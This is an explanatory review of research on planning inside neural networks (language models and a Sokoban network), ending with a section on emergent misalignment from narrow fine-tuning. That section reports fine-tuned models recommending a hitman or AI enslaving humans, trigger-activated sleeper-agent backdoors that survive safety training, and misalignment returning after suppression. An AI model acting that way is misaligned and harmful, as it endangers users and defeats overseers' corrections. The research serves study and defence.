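The main test consists of 458 descriptions of professions and objects that stop just before the article, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Planning here requires a representation of "accountant" that causes the model to write both the noun (forward planning) and the "an" before it (backward planning). The second condition excludes many cases. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next with or without that representation, so there is no backward planning.

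All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. This is little evidence of planning, because a model that always wrote "a" would be right for 353 of the 458 descriptions. In the 105 cases that called for "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy on these cases rose with model size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

The small models failed even though they had the knowledge they needed. In a second task, the prompt says that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, and the model has to continue "Now there". When the researchers supplied the verb, small models nearly always gave the right number, even if this meant writing "there are 1 dog". When the models had to choose the verb themselves, they wrote "are". They could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb. Models with 8 billion parameters or more chose the right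 verb every time.

Hanna and Ameisen then used transcoders to look for the planned noun inside the models. In the largest model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", and they activate features for saying "an". The researchers counted a feature as planning if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the score of the planned noun or responded mainly to texts containing it. Switching off these features in examples the model got right made "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five in examples it got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. Boosting random features did not help.

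Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly by repeating the interventions while holding all other features fixed, which blocks indirect effects. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. So much of the noun's influence on the article passes through the features for saying "an".

A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case choosing "an" would just be starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found the same kind of mechanism. A harder objection to answer is that the "accountant" features seem to represent accountants in general, so a model that understands the description would probably activate them whether or not it was preparing to write the word. The result still counts as look-ahead, though a very modest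 form, because a representation of the coming noun changes the current word.

The same approach worked less well in Spanish and Chinese. In Spanish, where the noun's gender determines whether "el" or "la" comes before it, the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, many nouns need a particular measure word before them, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping planning features between ten Chinese sentences produced the expected measure word in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest.

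Hanna and Ameisen conclude that a model learns a separate planning mechanism for each kind of task, starting with the mechanisms that serve common tasks and reduce its loss the most. A small model may have room for only some of them. This fits the finding by Maar and colleagues that rhyming and answering questions depend on different attention heads.

### A rhyme without a line to fit it

On couplets, the Qwen-3 models met only the first of the two conditions. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. It usually started the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that respond shortly before a line break became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picked up the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features near the start of the line, most of the models produced a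 rhyme more than two words early.

To change the target rhyme, the researchers weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it changed as well. But these words didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. When the researchers cut the last word from both the original and the steered line and had the steered model finish each one, it reached the new rhyme about equally often from both.

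In a few couplets, a feature for a specific word did seem to shape the short phrase leading up to that word. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even with the largest model, only about 10% of outputs made sense and contained the word with fitting words before it.

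### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test for planning that works on any text and doesn't fix in advance how far ahead the model looks. They examined Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, break activations down into features. A feature counts as a planning feature if it meets two criteria:

- *Future-token encoding*: read through the model's output stage, the feature favours a token that the model will write later.
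- *Precursor influence*: subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token after it, and the later token disappears from the output.

If a feature meets the first criterion but affects the later token only at the position just before it, the model is improvising. Nainani and colleagues leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

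Checking every feature at every position would take more than 40 million tests per prompt (26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer, and about 100 tokens). The researchers therefore start with the features that contribute most to the next token, keep those that point to a later token, and suppress features with the same target as a group. If the group meets the second criterion, they work backwards to find the earliest position where the effect still occurs.

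For the carrot couplet, no features in the tuned model met both criteria. Features for the sound of the rhyme and features for compulsion (as in "had to grab") together produced "habit", but only at the last word.

The results on code were mixed. The researchers used 60 short Python exercises that the tuned model solves, taken from a standard set called MBPP. They could label only 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation.

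One exercise asks for a function that sorts a list of pairs, such as ("English", 88), by the second value. Python counts from zero, so the second value has index 1, and the model's solution is:

`sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

After "marks", the model must choose between a comma, which introduces a sorting rule, and a closing bracket, which ends the command. Features that favour "1" are already active at "sorted". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket and the program failed its test. So the comma depended on features linked to a token eight places further on. But the features may represent the instruction to find the "second" value rather than the coming "1". Losing that instruction would also explain why the model left out the sorting rule.

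Another of their examples shows that the criteria can be too loose. The exercise begins "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the solution uses the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" in this formula back to the word "find". But a language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "find" don't depend on the words that follow. They can't contain a plan for this formula, even though suppressing a feature there removed the "2". The paper reports no comparison with random features, so some of the other planning labels may also reflect general disruption caused by suppressing features.

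### Does tuning create the planning?

The base version of Gemma 2 2B learned only by imitation, so it matters whether it plans too. It solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises. (The tuned version solved all 24 because the researchers had selected exercises it could solve.) The base model either doesn't plan or often plans badly.

When Nainani and colleagues applied their procedure to the base model, they found planning in many of these exercises and two ways it failed. On the tetrahedral numbers, the base model had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, which belongs to the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1). It wrote the wrong formula, but wrote the right one when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features. The other exercise was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. The tuned model prepared to sort the digits, while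 the base model prepared to look for the maximum. Suppressing the tuned model's "sort" features made it give the same wrong answer as the base model.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of target but doesn't create the ability to plan. Their conclusion is based on one small model and a few exercises, and the doubts about their criteria apply here too. Still, the repaired formula is better evidence than a broken program would be, because general disruption is unlikely to correct a mistake.

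Hanna and Ameisen compared base and tuned Qwen-3 models and found mixed results. From 1.7 billion parameters up, the base models were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an". Only the tuned models learned to choose "is" reliably, although the base models could also work out the number. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and tuning puts more emphasis on mathematics. They compared only what the models wrote, and their experiments on planning features used the tuned versions.

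### Why next-token training rewards preparation

If base models plan, training on the next token must somehow reward it. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* explains how this happens. The training loss is the sum of the prediction errors ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … at all positions in the text. The model uses the same parameters at every position, but one can treat each use separately and write θᵢ for the parameters as used at position i. Training then adjusts the parameters according to the sum

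Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the current position. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at that position to reduce errors at later ones, so they reward pre-caching.

To measure how much pre-caching matters, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the j > i terms. These models can still leave breadcrumbs, information that helps with the current prediction and happens to help with later ones, but their training doesn't reward pre-caching.

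The first experiment used a task that requires a model to compute values before it needs them. At each position the model reads a random number and a flag. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but when the flag is on it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sine of each result, and add up the sines. A two-layer model can hardly compute ten sines in one step, so it does much better if it computes each sine when it reads the number. In one version the flag was on only 1% of the time, so the model never needed about 90% of these sines. Ordinary training still taught it to compute them in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

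Pre-caching mattered much less on ordinary text. The table shows the loss of 124-million-parameter models that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch using the GPT-2 design.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model gets about 94% of the benefit of earlier text, so breadcrumbs are enough for most of that benefit. Wu and colleagues then continued training Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using both ordinary and myopic training. From 70 million parameters up, the gap between the two grew with model size. The training texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiments couldn't detect preparation over longer distances.

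Pre-caching and planning can occur separately. A model that stores a sine for later use has pre-cached something it needs to compute the answer, but hasn't represented the answer itself. Representing "accountant" at "is" is planning, but it helps the model predict "an" immediately, so the j = i terms reinforce it. A rhyme word chosen at the start of a line mostly helps with later words, so most of the reinforcement has to come from the weaker j > i terms. This may be one reason the Qwen-3 models learned to choose articles before they learned to plan lines of verse. Hanna and Ameisen themselves suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it only after simpler ways of reducing its loss.

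### Claims that rest on probes

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, claim that planning is much more widespread. They trained probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict six properties of the response it was about to write:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- the answer to a multiple-choice question
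- whether such an answer would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts

The probes did better than chance on all six, in base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they also worked on datasets they weren't trained on. Length and reasoning steps were harder to predict in the base models. Dong and colleagues call the results strong evidence that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

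The results show that the activations contain information about the response, but much of it may describe the prompt. A difficult medical question is likely to get a wrong answer, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the mistake even though the model hasn't planned it. Better-than-chance accuracy from the probe doesn't rule this out. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it remains to be shown whether the representations influence the response.

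In Hanna and Ameisen's patching test, swapping the activations rarely changed the story's animal to the intended one, which suggests that the influence is small in this case. They add that little in the stories prepares for the animal. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious. The patch worked better in Llama-3 8B, the only model from the original study that they retested, so the probe may have found something that Llama uses a little.

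### Where the studies disagree

Studies of language models give very different impressions of how common planning is, largely because they set different standards for it.

| Study | Standard | Where the models met it |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | A probe predicts properties of the response | All models tested |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes a later rhyme or answer and the words before it | All 23 models, from 1 billion parameters |
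| Ma and Rui | Patching the newline changes the rhyme | Gemma 3 27B only |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A represented word causes itself and fitting words before it | Articles and verbs, mainly in larger models; rarely in couplets |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing an early feature changes the next words and removes a later one | 13 of 60 code exercises; not the carrot couplet |

Maar and colleagues found that steered lines favour the new rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen found that they don't. Definitions alone don't explain this disagreement, which probably comes from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before the model chose the last word. Hanna and Ameisen kept it and continued to steer the model. This gave the model a strong cue to the rhyme whatever the second line said, so they could easily have missed a small adjustment to that line. However, subject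 matter may have inflated the adjustment that Maar and colleagues measured.

The results on articles are easier to reconcile. Maar and colleagues used easy questions and measured whether steering changed how often "an" appeared. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model chose the right article. Steering can shift how often a small model writes "an" even if the model still usually writes "a" where "an" is correct.

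Studies have also examined different token positions. The Haiku study found the planned word at the newline but didn't analyse the last word of the first line, where most open models store the rhyme. Size explains some of the remaining differences, since larger Qwen-3 models plan more than smaller ones. Something else about the model or its training must also matter, because Llama 3.1 70B barely uses the newline, while the much smaller Gemma 3 27B does use it.

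The evidence is narrower for base models alone. They can choose an article that suits the coming noun and words that make a later rhyme more likely. Weaker evidence suggests that a small base model prepares for later tokens in code. None of these studies shows a base model building a whole line towards a chosen word, as Haiku does, or any language model comparing where its options lead. The base version of Gemma 2 2B prepared two formulas for the tetrahedral numbers and wrote the wrong one.

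## A Sokoban network trained by reward, for comparison

A network that plans should be able to drop a plan it finds won't work, and should plan better when given more time to compute. Researchers have found both abilities in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It learned from rewards rather than by imitation, so it can serve as a comparison for networks trained by imitation.

### Why a wrong push can be fatal

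In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, and unless that corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved. Other fatal mistakes are harder to spot, such as putting the first box on the nearest target when that blocks the only way to the others. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area, and the median solution to the training levels takes 30 moves.

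Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Like Leela's network, it keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers per square and updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The network runs through the three layers three times before every move. It is also recurrent, meaning it keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished calculation.

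In training, the network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. It had no built-in search and no simulator of the game, and it was not trained on anyone else's solutions. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of new levels. Although it had trained with four boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

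Guez and colleagues also made the trained network take no action for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This raised its success rate on a harder set of levels by about 5%. They argued that planning should be judged by behaviour like this, but many heuristics together might produce some of it.

### A plan drawn on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC network. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. A second probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself.

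The probes produce a map of arrows when applied to every square, and most of the arrows form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also tried using probes to predict which move the network would make a given number of steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than the baseline. The network seems to store what will happen on each square rather than a numbered list of moves.

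The arrows change as the network computes. They grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then a longer one that replaced it. In another, the plan switched a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues picked these examples by eye, but they also measured the effect of extra time in 1,000 levels. While the network stood still for five steps, its internal plan increasingly matched its later actions.

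To test whether the network uses the plan, researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route and an arrow direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
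|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player's, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, as the chess pin experiment showed. However, the criterion for success was strict, because general disruption would rarely make a network solve a puzzle by one particular detour. Jenner's team had no comparable result for Leela.

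### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Giving the network six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

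The network also gains time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and about three quarters of the early ones disappear if the network has to stand still for six steps first. During a circle, the accuracy of the plan rises by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar stages of other games. Versions trained with the option to wait, at a smaller penalty than moving, replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

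Imitation would probably not teach this habit of walking in circles. An expert who already knows the solution has no reason to do it, so a record of expert play would contain few examples to copy. The habit helps DRC because its plans take time to form and acting too early can make it fail the level.

### How the network builds and drops a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's parameters. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel stores one number for every square. They identified 59 channels that hold the plan. In one of these, for instance, high activity at a square means that a box there will go right.

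They then erased what certain channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 plan channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing the stored information in only 37 randomly chosen plan channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

The network builds a route as follows:

- The input activates squares beside the boxes and the targets, which start the arrows there.
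- Learned weights extend each arrow by one square at a time. They favour going straight over turning.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and weaken it, so that another route can take over.
- When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

The third step is how the network revises a bad plan. To test it, the researchers searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan faded next to a square with a negative value. When they made the negative value positive, that part of the plan survived in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9% in the channels for moves coming soon, where negative values also have other functions.

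For the fourth step, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route quickly suppressed the other, but both stayed active when they removed the weights connecting the two directions. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had similar plan channels and route-extending weights, and most also had suppression between directions.

### Is it search?

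The two papers by Taufeeque's group differ on whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not, because they found no sign that it gives each plan a value and picks the plan with the highest one. The 2025 paper describes the plan channels' activity as similar to a value, and presents the network as an example of the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues had warned about.

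In one of the 2025 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues planted two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. These results indicate that the network normally chooses short routes only because they reach the target sooner as the arrows grow, not because it compares the lengths of finished routes.

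This is still search, though crude, since the network follows several routes, drops those that fail and picks one that succeeds. The network is less clearly an optimizer in Hubinger's sense, because much of its preference between routes comes from how the arrows spread rather than from an explicit objective. The account also doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

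### Which signs imitation-trained networks share

| Sign of planning | Sokoban network | Networks trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Probes can read future steps | Yes, about 50 steps ahead | Yes, including Leela's T82 and small path-finding networks |
| Changing a future step redirects the present choice | Yes | Yes for rhymes in base language models; in T82, changes disrupt the choice but haven't redirected it as intended |
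| Several candidates are active at once | Yes | Yes in T82 |
| A candidate loses support because it runs into an obstacle | Yes | Not shown within a forward pass |
| More computation on the same input improves the choice | Yes | Not shown in the chess and language models |

The last two signs are the strongest evidence. A stored pattern can include a future square and influence a move, as the critic of the Leela results pointed out. It is much harder to see how stored patterns alone would lead a network to start on a route, find a wall further along, and go back to try another. A network that only matched patterns would also gain little from processing the same board for longer.

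Some imitation-trained networks do something close to revising a plan. T82's provisional best move often changes from layer to layer, but nobody has traced such a change to the network computing a line of play and rejecting it. Networks trained on written records of searches do backtrack from dead ends, but they do it in the text they generate, and their training records contain many examples of backtracking.

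The lack of evidence for the last sign may have little to do with imitation, because T82 and ordinary language models can't spend longer on the same input within a forward pass. Taufeeque and colleagues relate their result to earlier work on recurrent networks that reason better with more iterations, so reward training may not be necessary for this benefit.

### Reward is not the only difference

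Two other networks trained by reward on Sokoban help separate the effect of recurrence from that of the training method. The first, a ResNet, has no recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues could read its plans nearly as well as DRC's, but extra steps didn't improve them, because the network starts its calculation afresh at every move. The second, tested by Guez and colleagues, was recurrent but didn't keep a separate list of numbers for each square, and it didn't benefit from extra steps either. So neither reward training nor recurrence is enough to make a network benefit from extra steps.

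A network may be able to revise a plan without recurrence. Bush and colleagues examined another ResNet, with 24 blocks of layers, and found a few Sokoban levels in which it seemed to correct its plan from one layer to the next. This preliminary evidence suggests that a network like T82, with 15 layers, might be able to do something similar within a forward pass.

The differences between Sokoban and chess also matter. Nothing in Sokoban moves unless the player moves it, whereas a chess player has to allow for an opponent. Each Sokoban move also affects only nearby squares, which suits a network that passes information between neighbouring squares. Plans are easier to find in Sokoban because the network usually carries them out, so researchers can use its later moves to train their probes, but most of the lines a chess player considers are never played.

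DRC is also much smaller than T82, with 1.29 million parameters to T82's 109 million, so T82 could be revising its plans in ways that nobody has found yet. Language models have billions of parameters and learn many tasks, and Hanna and Ameisen describe their planning abilities as piecemeal. A network that only plays Sokoban can use nearly all its capacity for one planning method.

The best way to isolate the effect of imitation would be to train the same network on the same game, once by imitation and once by reward. Guez and colleagues did part of this in 2019. They trained DRC by reward, and also trained it and a smaller version to copy an expert's Sokoban moves. The larger network generalised better to new levels, as it had under reward training. But they reported only how accurately the imitators predicted the expert's moves, not whether they benefited from extra steps or formed internal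 plans.

Other comparisons leave the same gap. Guez and colleagues mention MCTSnets, which solved 84% of Sokoban levels after learning from an expert, but that network had the structure of a tree search built in. Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers to imitate Sokoban solutions and searches, and judged them by their outputs. *Visual Semantic Planning using Deep Successor Representations* (2017) describes a network for tasks in simulated rooms that could learn by copying a planner or by reward. Reward training from scratch was impractical because there were too many possible actions, and the best results came from imitation followed by reward training. The comparison measured the network's performance, not whether it planned internally.

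No published study seems to have looked for plans inside the same network architecture after both reward training and imitation training. This should be feasible with DRC because its levels, code and trained networks are public. If a DRC network trained only on an expert's moves also redrew blocked routes and solved more levels with extra time, reward would not be necessary for either ability. If it did neither while predicting the expert's moves equally well, that would be the first good evidence that imitation itself hinders planning.

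## Fine-tuning on narrow examples that changes behaviour broadly

Imitation can also change what a language model appears to aim for, even in situations far removed from the training examples. Chess-GPT showed a mild form of this when it treated a random opening as the work of a weak player and continued to play weakly. In February 2025, researchers reported a more alarming form, in which a chat model trained to write unsafe code also began to recommend crimes.

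### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, purely by imitation, on a small set of 6,000 new examples. Each example paired a programming request with a reply containing code that had a security flaw, and the reply never mentioned the flaw.

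The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests, as expected. But it also gave strange answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when asked for its thoughts on AI, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. They had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and for coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for values and at least 50 for coherence. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

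The rate varies a lot with the questions and the model. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was only 6% on 48 questions the group had fixed in advance. On the selected questions, it was close to zero in weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini and about 50% in GPT-4.1. Asking for the answer as Python code, which resembles the training examples, raised the rate in every model trained on the insecure code.

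Models stayed harmless if they learned from secure code, or from the same insecure code in conversations where the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intention behind the replies matters more than the code. The effect differs from "jailbreaking", where training makes a model comply with harmful requests. Models trained on insecure code without a legitimate reason still refused most such requests, but offered harmful advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

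In one version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger. Evans reports in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that this model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present.

Later work has weakened the result for code with a legitimate purpose, which protects some models from misalignment much better than others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But with an added note that the answer was for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf found slightly more misalignment after the "educational" examples (4.5% to 8.0%) than after the plain insecure ones (1.8% to 5.2%).

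### Other data and other models

Other groups soon got the same effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found it with wrong answers in eight further subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) suggests a related cause, reporting that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned.

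Fine-tuning examples don't need to contain advice to change a model's behaviour broadly. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after learning from number sequences written by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

Broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning isn't specific to imitation, because Wang and colleagues also produced it by reinforcement learning with a reward for wrong answers. Most of the training text also came from other language models. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned from the start. Ordinary human text may therefore be much less likely to cause it.

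*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which experts failed to predict that fine-tuning on narrow examples would change behaviour broadly.

### A character the model already had

In Evans's explanation, a malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to slip a security flaw into someone's code, so each training step can raise the probability of the examples by making the assistant a little more malicious. Being malicious only about code would be enough to fit the examples, but none of them rewards the assistant for staying kind elsewhere.

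The same idea can be written as a rule for updating a guess about who is speaking:

new odds of malicious = old odds × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | careful)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the odds of an assistant being malicious rather than careful start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious assistant inserts a hidden flaw 50% of the time and a careful one 1% of the time. One flawed reply raises the chance that the assistant is malicious from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for flawed code for a class, both assistants would supply it, so the odds wouldn't change. Training rewards the same shift, though it doesn't carry out this calculation. Nadaf calls this the inference account and contrasts it with an accumulation account, in which the broad change is an accident because some parameters that serve the narrow task also affect other behaviour.

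Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the features' activity before and after fine-tuning. Of the features that had become more active, they kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers. Several of the other features represent sarcasm or satirical bad advice, so the models seem to draw on more than one kind of character.

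Nadaf tested the idea in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same replies through the model twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The difference in activations gave a small set of "persona" directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then added these directions to the activations or removed them. Without any intervention, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time.

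| Intervention | Persona directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed only after fine-tuning | about a third less misalignment | almost no change |
| Added to the original model, at the strongest usable dose | 45.4% | no misalignment |

Random directions were too easy a comparison in the chess pin experiment, and they may be too easy here as well. Nadaf partly addressed this by excluding the overlap with a direction for the model's normal assistant role, and the misalignment still fell to zero. A bigger problem is that removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The result may therefore show only that a model must be able to represent a reckless speaker before it can learn to act like one.

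Nadaf's model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show that the character came from pretraining. Other evidence suggests that it did. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model, although they had to put their questions inside a coding task to get anything but code, which makes the misalignment rates hard to interpret. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to the features that control misalignment in four open models, and found many stories about villains and domination. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Fine-tuning on the stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on them did. Models may therefore learn the character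 from such stories but need something else to connect it to the assistant.

Soligo and colleagues also trained a model to learn the narrow bad habit without changing its behaviour broadly, by adding a penalty to the training loss. But the broad solution fitted the training examples better and was more robust to small disturbances, which helps explain why ordinary training arrives at it first.

Two rival accounts give the persona a smaller role. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as an erosion of safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It suggests testing this by protecting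 that ability during fine-tuning. If the assistant still becomes harmful, the two kinds of damage are separable.

### Removing the effect and bringing it back

The misalignment is easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Training it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice, an unrelated subject, left only 0.5% of its answers misaligned.

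Dubiński and colleagues showed that this kind of success can be misleading. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, the insecure-code GPT-4o passed the ordinary questions. But when the prompt asked for an answer as a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. This effect is small, but it was much larger in models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat. In some cases, over a fifth of their answers to code-like prompts were misaligned, although they gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts.

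Developers can also add an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, so that the examples are weaker evidence of the assistant's character. This reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, but similar instructions later brought the misalignment back, sometimes even when those instructions meant the opposite.

In the earlier *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour persisted through supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that it was most persistent in the largest models. Hubinger and colleagues chose the trigger and included the bad behaviour in the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues found that a trigger can also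 form unintentionally when the harmful examples share a format or topic, and that the resulting behaviour can be worse than anything in the examples.

### A disposition or an outcome?

Researchers can test whether a fine-tuned model has a disposition or is pursuing an outcome by blocking its usual behaviour and observing whether it finds another way to reach the same result. That other way should be one that never appeared in the training data. For example, a waiter with a rude disposition is rude to everyone. A waiter who wants one particular customer to leave might try rudeness, then slow service, then a claim that the kitchen has closed, and will stop once the customer has gone.

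Emergent misalignment looks much more like a disposition than the pursuit of a goal. Recommending a hitman to one user and praising Nazis to another doesn't bring about any single outcome, and Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "non-goal-directed". In the version with a trigger, the same disposition appears only when the trigger is present. The trained response of the models in *Sleeper Agents* persisted, but that doesn't show that they would have found another way to get the same result if the response had failed.

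There is also direct evidence against a stable goal. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, put 175 clear questions to each model 20 times, and had another model group the answers that one speaker could sincerely hold together. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the effective number of positions is

e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Twenty compatible answers give a score of 1, and an even split between two incompatible positions gives 2. Leading chat models averaged about 1.06, while the insecure-code model averaged about 2.4. When asked who it was, the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities across its answers. When asked about unintended goals, it gave seeking maximum power as a goal in one answer and making the world a better place in another.

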